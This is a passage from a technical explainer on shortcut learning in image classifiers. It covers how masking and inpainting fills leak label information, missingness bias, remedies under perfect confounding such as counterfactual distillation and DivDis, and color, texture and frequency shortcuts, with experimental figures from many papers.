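How much harm this does depends on the images the classifier is used on. If none of them has a gray ellipse, the network will never classify a cancer as benign because of one. As with the patch, though, the network would learn little about lesions from the covered images, and a missing ellipse could cause false alarms. The harm is greatest if a clinic automatically covers patches before classifying an image, because gray ellipses then appear beside malignant lesions too, and the network again classifies cancers as benign.

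### What the outline reveals

The shape of a cover can also reveal information about the object beneath it. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the set of photographs in nine classes that Chang and colleagues later used to compare fills. One version blacks out each object along its outline, and another blacks out a rectangle around it. Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy.

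| Training images | Accuracy on black silhouettes | Accuracy on black rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (large set) | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| Black silhouettes | 70.9% | 36.8% |
| Black rectangles | 37.9% | 54.3% |

The first row overstates the leak, because a rectangle also hides the background closest to the object. The second row is better evidence, because backgrounds had no connection to the label in that network's training. Most of its 26.7% therefore probably came from outlines, or from bits of the object that an imprecise mask left visible.

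Rectangles hide an object's outline but still show its size. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds reached 23.6% accuracy on the images with black rectangles. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that a classifier could also infer the class just from where the missing pixels are. It warns against filling those pixels with a reserved value, since a network can then reconstruct the exact mask.

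This leak matters most for edits that remove the core feature, because the hole has the shape of the object. An ellipse over a color patch shows only that a patch was there, but in ISIC that is still enough to predict "benign".

### How networks respond to missing regions

Covering part of an image can distort predictions even when the cover has no connection to the label, because the network may not have been trained on anything like it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With half of each image missing, its predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Even with only a quarter missing, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the picture.

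Jain and colleagues call this *missingness bias*. One way to measure it is to compare how often the network predicts each class before and after masking:

$$\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of clean images assigned to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of masked ones. If a network calls 50% of clean scans healthy and 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.19. The measure misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction.

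This bias can be dangerous in medicine when it favors a healthy diagnosis. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found that black squares pushed a brain-scan classifier toward "healthy" even when the tumor was still visible. Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear correction to its output scores, so that its predictions on masked images match those on the clean originals. It often worked as well as retraining. The correction could help clinics that have to cover part of an image, but the network would learn nothing new about tumors.

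Training on masked images also reduces the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with half of the squares missing at random, its predictions became much more stable. However, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) argue in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that such training does not stop a network from using the mask's shape. The network learns to tolerate random missing squares, but it can still use a hole's shape or position when either predicts the label.

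Another option is to use a vision transformer, which splits an image into small squares, called tokens, and can process it with some left out, so no fill is needed. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the bias. But the remaining tokens keep their positions, so a transformer trained with tokens missing only from benign images could in principle learn to recognize the gap.

### What each fill destroys and leaves behind

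| Fill | What it destroys | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant color | All variation inside the region | A flat area with a sharp edge |
| Blur | Fine detail | Overall color and rough shape, plus an unnaturally smooth area |
| Random noise | The original content, if the noise replaces it fully | Grainy texture |
| Shuffled pixels | The arrangement of the content | The original colors, plus grainy texture |
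| Tiled background | The original content | Repeated texture, visible joins and extra background |
| Generative inpainting | The original content, if the model does not redraw it | Faint processing traces and invented detail |

Blur is a poor choice for removing color patches, since a blurred blue patch is still blue. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize the subject of photographs they had blurred completely. Blur caused less missingness bias than solid colors did, but partly because it removed less. Similarly, average-color fills hardly change pixels that were already close to the average, according to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022).

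Tiling avoids a black rectangle but can strengthen another cue. Xiao and colleagues filled the rectangle with copies of a strip of background, and the network trained on the large set of ordinary photographs classified 43.6% of these images correctly, compared with 34.0% for black rectangles. They avoided learned inpainting because a model might fill a gap on a flower with an insect, which was one of the classes. Balasubramanian and Feizi similarly describe an inpainting model that redraws a dog's snout because a snout is the most likely content. Inpainting can also restore a known shortcut, and Nauta and colleagues enlarged their masks partly because a few leftover patch pixels could lead the model to redraw the patch.

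This could also help explain the results of Chang and colleagues. A network could learn to give a removed object's class a low probability by responding to the gray box, without learning anything about the object. Inpainting makes this harder, which may be why it slightly outperformed gray boxes on conflicting backgrounds. Filling the background with noise or shuffled pixels worked best. Those edits affected images of every class, so the odd texture did not reveal the label. However, the object and background edits also differed in what the network could learn from them, so the artifact is only one possible reason for the gap.

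A constant fill can even impair the image generator that makes the edits. *PCaPaint* (2026) describes generators that learn to paint a tumor into a hole in a healthy scan. When the hole had a constant fill, an existing generator learned to reproduce its input scan instead of painting a realistic tumor. Filling the hole with noise reduced the problem.

### Did inpainted skin become a new shortcut?

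Nauta and colleagues inpainted only benign training images, so they acknowledge that they may have replaced one confounder with another. To check, they inpainted random ellipses in test images that had never contained a patch. The table shows the share of lesions each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Original network | Network trained on inpainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unedited | 90.2% | 86.8% |
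| Malignant, random ellipse inpainted | 87.0% | 79.3% |
| Benign without a patch, unedited | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign without a patch, random ellipse inpainted | 55.9% | 63.2% |
| Benign with its patch inpainted | 78.8% | 99.3% |

They conclude that there is little evidence of a new shortcut, because most predictions barely changed. But inpainting moved both networks toward "benign", and it moved the retrained one about twice as far. The retrained network lost 7.5 points on malignant lesions, while the original lost 3.2. A network that had learned to associate artificial skin with benign lesions would behave this way.

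The evidence is not conclusive. Some of the random ellipses covered part of the lesion, and the retrained network may have had more predictions close to the decision threshold. The 99.3% in the last row is also ambiguous, because the network may have recognized the inpainting or learned other features of the photographs that had patches. Any new shortcut was much weaker than the old one, since real patches had misled the original network far more often.

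Nauta and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated classifier might detect the inpainting more easily. As a remedy, they suggest inpainting random areas of other training images as well, but they did not test this.

### How good generative edits are now

Newer editors produce more convincing pictures, but their edits can still be bad. Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, prompted OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to erase labels and markers from 200 X-rays of children's hands while preserving the anatomy. They made three edited copies of each image and gave them to networks trained on the original X-rays.

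The average error in estimated bone age rose from 6.3 to 30.1 months. Most of this was overestimation, and some edited hands had fused growth plates, a sign of maturity. A linear correction reduced the error only to 19.6 months. A second set of networks, which predicted the child's sex, mistook 85 of the 100 girls for boys, up from 12. For 29.5% of the children, the prediction differed among the three edited copies.

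This was a harsh test, because the researchers described the markers only in words and allowed the editor to change the whole image. A mask around each marker would have protected the hand better, but even masked edits can leave traces elsewhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) finds that a common type of inpainting subtly alters the whole image, and that classifiers easily learn to recognize the change. If a developer edits only benign images, this trace could predict "benign" even outside the mask.

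Small marks are also hard to erase completely. *MedQA-MM* (2026) includes follow-up instructions for removing arrows and circles from medical images. The editor must clean up leftover edge pixels and "ghost strokes" without adding replacement marks.

Methods for editing one property of an image at a time have improved. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods were often slow, produced noise instead of a meaningful change, or altered several properties at once, such as hair color and gender. Its new method represents an image as a combination of learned features, changes one of them and generates a new image from the result. It is up to 2,000 times faster than the leading alternative.

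One experiment applied image editing to a classifier that told freight cars from passenger cars partly by the railway tracks. Training on the edited images raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors. This result is encouraging for shortcuts that have no separate region to mask. It does not show that editing leaves no traces in the images, because a classifier can improve even when its training images contain such traces.

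### Making the edit uninformative

The most direct remedy is to apply the same edit at the same rate to images with either label. In ISIC, 46.5% of the benign images have patches to cover, so the developer would also place ellipses over bare skin in 46.5% of the malignant images.

| Training images | Benign | Malignant | Share benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gray ellipse | 8,973 | 1,165 | 88.5% |
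| Without one | 10,325 | 1,341 | 88.5% |

The ellipse alone no longer predicts the label. Ellipses have to appear at the same rate in both classes, because putting one on every malignant image would create the opposite shortcut, since every image without an ellipse would be benign. Their sizes, positions and fills should also match across classes. Even then, the benign lesions beside ellipses may be easier to diagnose, so the ellipse could still help predict the label in combination with the lesion.

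The same reasoning applies to adding patches. If a developer pastes them only beside malignant lesions, a visible seam around a patch predicts cancer. Cutting out the patches in benign images and replacing them with pasted ones would put seams in both classes. If an editor alters the whole image, images from both classes should go through it.

Varying the fill makes it harder for the network to rely on one color or texture. Varying it doesn't help if every kind of fill appears only on benign images, since the network can learn to recognize them all.

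Xiao and colleagues provide evidence that editing every training image the same way does not introduce a new shortcut. They trained a network only on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so every image had pasting artifacts. It classified 71.5% of similar test composites and 73.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it did not rely on the artifacts. A network trained on ordinary photographs reached 86.0% on ordinary photographs, but it could use the backgrounds.

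Testing needs similar care. Plumb and colleagues, whose SPIRE method balances gray boxes across labels where it can, also tested only on unedited photographs. ISIC has no unedited photographs of malignant lesions beside patches, so the next best test there uses a control edit that doesn't change what the shortcut indicates about the label. When Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto different backgrounds from the same class, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8%. With backgrounds from random classes, it fell to 53.6%. Only this further drop of about 20 points measures the effect of changing the background's class.

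### Does a penalty avoid the problem?

A gradient penalty doesn't change the training images, so it can't create a link between a gray box and a label. This is an advantage when a developer can't edit both classes in the same way, or when the editor damages the core feature.

The advantage is smaller for penalties based on other attribution methods. Some methods measure a region's importance by covering it, which brings missingness bias back. Jain and colleagues tested one such method, LIME, with eight cover colors. For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different colors agreed only slightly more than random ones would.

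Edited test images can also make a penalty look worse than it is. A network trained with a penalty has never seen a covered patch, unlike one trained on thousands of them. When Heo and colleagues filled patches with a flat average color, some of the lost accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar ellipse this created rather than from the missing patch. Placing the same ellipse on images that never had a patch would help separate the two effects.

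Despite their artifacts, SPIRE's edits had a large benefit on unedited photographs, even in the runway task, where Plumb and colleagues could not balance the gray boxes used to cover airplanes. The boxes had the same correlation with the label as the airplanes they covered. Pasting airplanes into street images probably helped by making the airplane itself a less reliable cue.

Plumb and colleagues note that a developer could combine penalties with SPIRE. Penalizing the gradient inside the filled region would discourage the network from relying on the fill. But the penalty would not cover any trace the editor left outside the mask.

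## Training data in which every example carries the shortcut

More than half of the benign lesions in ISIC have no patch, so the dataset still contains some evidence that separates the patch from the diagnosis. Under perfect confounding ($\rho=1$), no training image provides such evidence. This would happen if, for example, a hospital took all its positive scans on one machine and all its negative scans on another.

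### Reweighting has nothing to upweight

With two labels and two shortcut values, perfect confounding leaves two of the four groups empty. The weight needed to balance the groups grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, and at $\rho=1$ the empty groups have no images to weight. The two remaining groups are the two classes, so group DRO balances the classes and does nothing about the shortcut. JTT upweights the images that a first network gets wrong, but the shortcut matches the label in those images too.

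Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* by removing every counterexample from the training sets of three benchmarks. In their version of CelebA, the label was whether the person's mouth was slightly open, and the shortcut was lipstick. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test sets that still contained all the groups. DivDis, their own method, also uses unlabeled images and 16 extra labels.

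| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Standard | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

Group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 55.6%, so it was close to guessing across the dataset, even though it looks much better than standard training.

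### Why the training data cannot settle the question

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, no method that uses only those images and their labels would solve the shortcut problem.

1. Two rules could have produced the labels: the label names the bird, or it names the background.
2. Both rules give every training image the same label, so they produce identical training sets.
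3. A training procedure that receives only the images and labels therefore returns the same classifier whichever rule is true.
4. The rules give opposite labels to a waterbird on land, so any prediction for that image is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

On images where the bird and background conflict, a classifier's accuracies under the two rules therefore add up to 100%, as Alavi proves for a model with one core feature and one shortcut. A classifier that scores 90% if the label names the bird would score 10% if it names the background. Choosing between the two rules requires knowledge from outside the training data.

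In practice a network will still tend to learn one rule over another, but that tendency comes from its design, not the data. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), networks biased toward shape generalized much better than standard networks when a shortcut fully predicted the training labels. The bias helped because shape happened to be the right feature.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that a similar ambiguity exists even with counterexamples, if nobody specifies which feature is the shortcut. They describe colored digits whose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and whose color agrees 85% of the time. The combined data would look the same whether shape or color was the stable feature. They built one dataset of each kind and reversed the unstable feature in most of the test images. A method that tries to infer the stable feature without outside help reached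 67.2% accuracy when it was shape and 17.8% when it was color. Standard training reached 14.5% and 80.1%. A method that was also given which of two sources each image came from, and could therefore use the change in correlation between them, reached 66.4% for shape and 84.7% for color.

When counterexamples exist, a developer can resolve this ambiguity by labeling the shortcut. At $\rho=1$ those labels don't help, because they are identical to the class labels.

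### What each remedy adds

| Remedy | Information beyond images and class labels | At $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | Shortcut labels | Fails, because they duplicate the class labels |
| Penalty on a learned direction | Shortcut labels | Fails for the same reason |
| Penalty on a masked region | The shortcut's location | Can work |
| Masking or randomization | The shortcut's location and new content for it | Can work |
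| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | An image generator and a teacher | Can work if the teacher is reliable |
| Disagreeing models | Unlabeled images that break the correlation, plus a few labels | Can work if one model finds the core feature |

A mask remains useful because it marks the shortcut's position, which doesn't depend on the labels. Decoy MNIST was perfectly confounded, and penalizing the gradient on the squares still restored normal accuracy. Randomization also works in theory, reducing the shortcut's weight to exactly zero in Alavi's linear model with noiseless data.

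*What is Missing?* (2026) reports a skin-lesion test in which all the benign training images had color patches and none of the malignant ones did. A network trained with a penalty on the patches did well on images without patches, but it still misclassified malignant lesions when the researchers added patches to them. They conclude that the network was relying on the absence of patches. This is possible because the malignant training images have empty masks, so the penalty never applies to them. Every image in Decoy MNIST has a square, so no mask is empty. The method proposed in *What is Missing?*, which also targets reliance on absence, matched the average accuracy of a network trained on unbiased data.

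Penalties that act on a direction inside the network have a more basic problem. Suppose the core feature shifts a layer's average activations by $c$ between the two classes, and the shortcut shifts them by $d$. Comparing images with and without the shortcut should reveal $d$, but at $\rho=1$ it also compares the two classes, so the result is $c+d$. If the output is linear in the activations, with weights $w$, a strong penalty on that direction forces

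$$w\cdot(c+d)=0 .$$

The average output is then the same for both classes. The network can respond to the core feature only if it responds equally strongly to the shortcut in the opposite direction. Comparing images within one class would normally avoid this problem, but at $\rho=1$ no class contains both images with the shortcut and images without it. A developer could paste the shortcut into copies of images and measure how the activations change, but that requires editing the data.

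### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Another option is to generate the missing images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do this with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which starts from a classifier that has already learned the shortcut:

1. For each training image, an image generator makes small changes until the classifier predicts a different label.
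2. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the feature that determines the label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the larger set and repeats the process, then keeps the version whose altered images the teacher accepts most often.

(The paper's text also adds images in which the feature did change, with the new label, but its pseudocode leaves them out.)

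Suppose a classifier detects smiles by looking for a copyright tag. The generator can make it predict "smiling" for a serious face by adding a tag without changing the mouth. The teacher still labels the face serious, so the training set gains a serious face with a tag. At $\rho=1$, it had none before. The classifier's mistakes determine which images the generator makes, so the developer doesn't have to name the shortcut.

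The main experiment used five datasets. For the first four, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images and set a correlation parameter to 0.96. If this is the ordinary correlation coefficient, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of images, leaving about 20 counterexamples. The fifth dataset, of follicle images, kept its natural correlation. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups.

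| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC (latent gradient penalty) | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, with tag | 51.3% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD scored highest on every dataset except Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, where the penalty did better. Adding images from a similar generator, without a teacher, helped far less: it raised accuracy to 54.9% on the squares and 63.1% on the smiles, and left the other three results unchanged. Several baseline scores are identical to those in Delzer and Bender's later comparison, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

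Bender and colleagues then varied the correlation on the squares and the smiles. As it rose, the uncorrected network, DFR and the latent penalty got sharply worse. CFKD stayed very stable on the squares and fairly stable on the smiles, and it still worked when the correlation was 1.0. They report no results for DFR or the latent penalty at 1.0 because neither method applies there. They also write that no existing method can handle full correlation, but they overlook region masks and DivDis.

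Most of these runs used an *oracle teacher*, a second network trained on an extended dataset without the artificial correlation. That dataset includes the counterexamples that are missing from the classifier's training data at $\rho=1$. A developer with enough labeled, unconfounded data to train such a teacher could simply train the classifier on it. The sweep therefore shows that a classifier can learn from a teacher through generated images, even when the original data contain no counterexamples. CFKD also improved accuracy when the correlation was zero, so some of its benefit doesn't come from correcting the known shortcut. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher also corrects unknown confounders.

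They tested more realistic teachers only on the squares, at a correlation of 0.6. After one round, a person's judgments improved the classifier, and so did an automatic check of whether the changes fell inside a mask of the core feature. The oracle did best, and a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. The mask-based teacher is the most relevant to a known shortcut because it needs no unconfounded images, but it has not been tested at $\rho=1$.

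The choice of generator also matters. With three older generators, accuracy on Camelyon17 was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, no better than the uncorrected network's. CFKD also helped less when the starting network was stronger. It added 23 points to a small network trained from scratch on Camelyon17, but only 3 to 5 points to classifiers built on UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images.

### Training models that disagree

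A developer without masks or a generator can train several models that all fit the training data, then choose between them. The find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues trains each new model to avoid the inputs that earlier ones used. DivDis instead compares the models' predictions on unlabeled images from the setting where the model will be used. Some of these images must break the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

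DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. For heads $f_1,f_2,\dots$ the loss is

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy on the labeled images. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled images, which is zero when the predictions are independent. $R$ keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that no head can give every unlabeled image the same label. If half of the unlabeled waterbirds are on land and half of the unlabeled landbirds are on water, the two heads can keep all three terms low when one predicts from the bird and the other from the background.

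Lee and colleagues try to make the heads' predictions independent rather than completely opposed, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another on the unlabeled images is still using the same feature.

To choose a head, the developer labels the images on which the heads disagree most. One correctly labeled waterbird on land is enough to separate a bird classifier from a background classifier. In a test that paired handwritten digits with photographs of vehicles, a single label did identify the better head. Random images are less efficient, since the heads agree on many of them. For $N$ heads, choosing the best with probability at least $1-\delta$ takes at most about

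$$m=\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a gap of 50 points and 95% confidence, that is about 35 labels. On perfectly confounded versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels outperformed DFR with 128.

The gain was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a drain whose correlation with the label occurred naturally and was incomplete. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737.

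Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that these methods depend heavily on the unlabeled images. DivDis works best when the shortcut agrees with the correct label in half of those images, while a rival method that maximizes disagreement works best when the shortcut is always wrong. Outside these ideal conditions, accuracy dropped by up to 30 points. It fell to chance as the unlabeled images became fully confounded too, as expected from the identification argument, because such images don't help distinguish the two rules.

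Training more models does not solve this. Suppose the correct label for each of two unlabeled images is 1. The labelings (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) differ from each other on at least half of the images, yet none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur on larger sets of images, with almost twice as many models as images. Diversity therefore helps only if the network already tends to learn the core feature. In their experiments, the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. With one such network on perfectly confounded Waterbirds, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 48% to 52% whether it used two, three, four or five heads.

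*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method with looser requirements for the unlabeled data. ACE trains the heads to disagree only on the images where they already disagree most. The developer sets a minimum share of images on which the features conflict, and ACE doesn't force disagreement on the rest. Across six perfectly confounded datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when 10% of the unlabeled images had conflicting features. With a minimum of 50%, it beat them when at least half of the images did, but performed poorly when fewer did. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can also learn to disagree about irrelevant features.

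ACE is a weaker choice when the training data contains counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds data was 70.9%, whereas group DRO and DFR have exceeded 90% in other experiments that used shortcut labels.

### Choosing settings when the validation data are confounded too

Ordinary validation accuracy is least useful at $\rho=1$, because the shortcut gives the right label on every validation image from the same source, so accuracy on these images can't reveal that a model relies on it. Two models that are each right on 99% of these images can disagree on at most 2% of them, however much their predictions differ on images where the shortcut and the core feature conflict. If the core feature gives the right label only 90% of the time, a model that uses the shortcut scores 10 points higher than one that uses the core feature.

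Some methods offer a substitute for validation accuracy. CFKD uses the teacher's acceptance rate, which is only as reliable as the teacher. ACE uses its own loss on held-out labeled and unlabeled images, which should worsen once the assumed share of conflicting images exceeds the true share. Daniels and colleagues found this signal very strong on synthetic data and moderately strong on realistic data, but they used test results to decide how much worsening was too much.

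A small labeled sample without the correlation is more direct. Suppose one model follows the core feature and is right on 90% of conflicting images, while the other follows the shortcut and is right on the remaining 10%. Testing both models on one labeled conflicting image identifies the better one 90% of the time, and a majority vote over five does so 99% of the time. If the sample is balanced, about half of its images conflict, so ten random images would usually be enough.

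Tuning takes more data, because the candidate settings may differ in accuracy by only a few points. With 20 conflicting images, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and with 100 images it is still about 8 points. A developer with only a few such images should use them to choose between models that rely on different features, and fix the other settings in advance.

Counterexamples can also help in training. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut in Alavi's noiseless linear model have equal magnitudes, with weights $w_c$ and $w_s$. Ordinary images have a margin proportional to $w_c+w_s$, and the widest-margin boundary uses both features equally. A single genuine counterexample has a margin proportional to $w_c-w_s$. With the overall size of the weights fixed, the smaller of the two margins is now largest when $w_s=0$, so one image is enough to stop the widest-margin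 boundary from using the shortcut. Real networks are unlikely to learn this much from one image, because gradient descent approaches that boundary very slowly and a flexible network can memorize the counterexample.

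## Shortcuts in color, texture and frequency

A mask can mark a color patch beside a lesion, but it can't separate a tint from the tissue it colors. In the cancer images that Delzer and Bender used, tissue from one hospital looks pink and tissue from the other purple, and the color covers every cell the classifier has to examine. Texture, fine detail and object size cause the same difficulty, because each is a property of the pixels that also show the core feature.

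### Why a mask over the whole image fails

If the shortcut covers the whole image, its mask is 1 everywhere, and the gradient penalty discourages the classifier from responding to any pixel. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 pixels as input, half on a lesion and half on the skin around it, with weight $w_d$ on pixel $d$. A tint that adds $c$ to every pixel changes the output by $c\sum_d w_d$, while the penalty grows with $\sum_d w_d^2$.

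| What the classifier does | Weights | Response to the tint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the tint | 0.01 on every pixel | 1 | 0.01 |
| Compares lesion with skin | 0.01 on the lesion, −0.01 on the skin | 0 | 0.01 |

The penalty is the same for both, so it gives training no reason to prefer the comparison over the tint.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, tested a full mask. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age ranges, after brightening some of the images in one range. When they then brightened every test image, a VGG-16 network classified 49.8% of them correctly, both with and without the pixel penalty. The penalty didn't change its accuracy on ordinary images either, so the chosen penalty strength was probably too weak to have any effect.

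A stronger penalty can do damage. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study this in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?*, using a linear model whose inputs are concepts instead of pixels. Some concepts are known causes of the label. The rest come from a pretrained network and include both real causes and shortcuts, which the developer can't tell apart. They penalize the model's weights instead of an attribution map. In a linear model, each weight is the gradient with respect to its input, so a penalty on squared weights is also a gradient penalty.

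Suppose a core feature and a shortcut both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the label equals the core feature. Least squares gives them weights of 1 and 0. Adding a squared penalty of strength 0.5 on both weights changes them to 0.53 and 0.25. The model now uses the shortcut because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squared weights. Penalizing only the shortcut's weight leaves the weights at 1 and 0.

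This example contradicts part of the paper's first proposition, that a squared penalty never increases the weight of a shortcut. The proof shows that weights shrink along certain mixtures of the features, but not that each feature's weight shrinks. In the paper's own simulations, the squared penalty also increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut was correlated with causes that the developer hadn't identified, and so did two penalties that favor sparse weights. The only method that worked penalized the shortcut 1,000 times as strongly as the other features, which requires knowing which feature is the shortcut. On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also made predictions worse.

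### Equalizing or randomizing the property

A developer who knows the shortcut property can often change it directly. Alavi could randomize a color tint and a striped pattern exactly because a program had drawn both. Edits to natural shortcuts are usually less exact and can remove information needed for the diagnosis.

**Color.** *Color jitter* shifts the brightness, contrast or hue of each training image by a new random amount each time the image is used. Under squared loss, small shifts of the whole image are equivalent to penalizing $\sigma^2\big(\sum_d f_d\big)^2$, by the formula of Ballyk and colleagues, where $f_d$ is the derivative for pixel $d$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shift. The penalty is $\sigma^2$ for the classifier that uses the tint and zero for the one that compares lesion with skin, so jitter distinguishes the two classifiers, which a full mask can't do.

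The color shifts have to be large, though. Suppose all the cancer images are 20 levels redder than the healthy ones. Random shifts of up to 5 levels in either direction leave the two sets separate. With shifts of up to 40 levels, the tint alone still gives the right label 62.5% of the time. Setting every image to the same average color removes this cue, but it also removes any real information in that average.

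Dreyer and colleagues' formula for brightening X-rays turns a pixel value $v$ into $0.7v+76.5$. Subtracting each image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels that change, apart from rounding, so two lines of preprocessing would have removed the shortcut. But this would also have removed real differences in overall brightness, which may carry information about bone density.

**Stain.** Pathologists color tissue with dyes, usually purple for cell nuclei and pink for the material around them. A pixel's optical density, the negative logarithm of the share of light that passes through the tissue there, is roughly the sum of each dye's color times its amount. *Stain normalization* uses this relationship to estimate the dye colors in each image, then replaces them with those of a reference slide and keeps the amounts. Many versions also rescale the amounts, which can hide unusually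 dark nuclei, a common sign of cancer. If one hospital supplied nearly all the cancer images, the software may also treat a color difference caused by the disease as a difference between laboratories. Neither Dreyer and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender compared their penalties with jitter or normalization, so there is no direct evidence on which works better for color.

**Texture.** In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet altered by style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the colors and brushwork of a painting. Each picture got a randomly chosen style, so texture no longer indicated the class. On images whose shape and texture came from different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs followed the shape in 22% of its decisions, and one trained on the stylized pictures did so in 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in 2020 that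 simpler changes, such as color distortion, noise and blur, also shift networks toward shape. In 2021 Mummadi and colleagues found that networks trained on stylized pictures do better on corrupted images because of the variety of styles, not because they use shape. Style transfer is a poor choice when texture is the core feature, as it often is in images of tissue and skin.

**Frequency.** A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast ones for edges and grain. A scanner that weakens some of these waves leaves a trace across the whole image. If the developer knows which frequency band the scanner weakens, deleting that band from every image makes them all alike in that band. If the images don't already carry the trace, the developer could instead weaken the band in a random half of each class, which makes the trace uninformative about class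 and keeps the detail in the other half. Either edit makes disease signs in that band harder to learn.

Dreyer and colleagues also hid text in the last two or three binary digits of each pixel value in skin images. Setting the last three digits to zero would erase the text without changing any pixel by more than 7 levels out of 255.

**Size.** In the images of ovarian follicles, size correlates with maturity, but the valid criterion is the number of cell layers. Scaling every follicle to the same width might not remove this shortcut, because the cells in large follicles would then look smaller than those in small ones, and a network could infer the original size from them.

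Length causes a similar problem in text. Developers of language models train a *reward model* to score answers the way people would, and such models often learn to favor long or neatly formatted answers. Length can't be masked because it isn't contained in any span of words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts instead. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher. Other training examples attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences in length or style when neither answer is relevant. The method doesn't require a list of shortcuts. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains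 of up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning.

### Penalizing a direction inside the network

Explanation penalties can also single out a property, if the developer measures sensitivity inside the network instead of at the pixels. A tint changes every pixel, but it may shift the activations of a deeper layer in roughly the same direction for every image. RR-ClArC, the penalty on a direction $v$ that Delzer and Bender tested, relies on this. Its designers, Dreyer and colleagues, fine-tune the network with the loss

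$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\Big(\nabla_a\big[r\cdot \tilde f(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ holds the activations of the chosen layer, $\tilde f$ is the rest of the network, with one output per class, and $r$ is a list of class weights. The layers up to $a$ stay frozen. Otherwise the network could move the shortcut to another direction, where the penalty wouldn't reach it.

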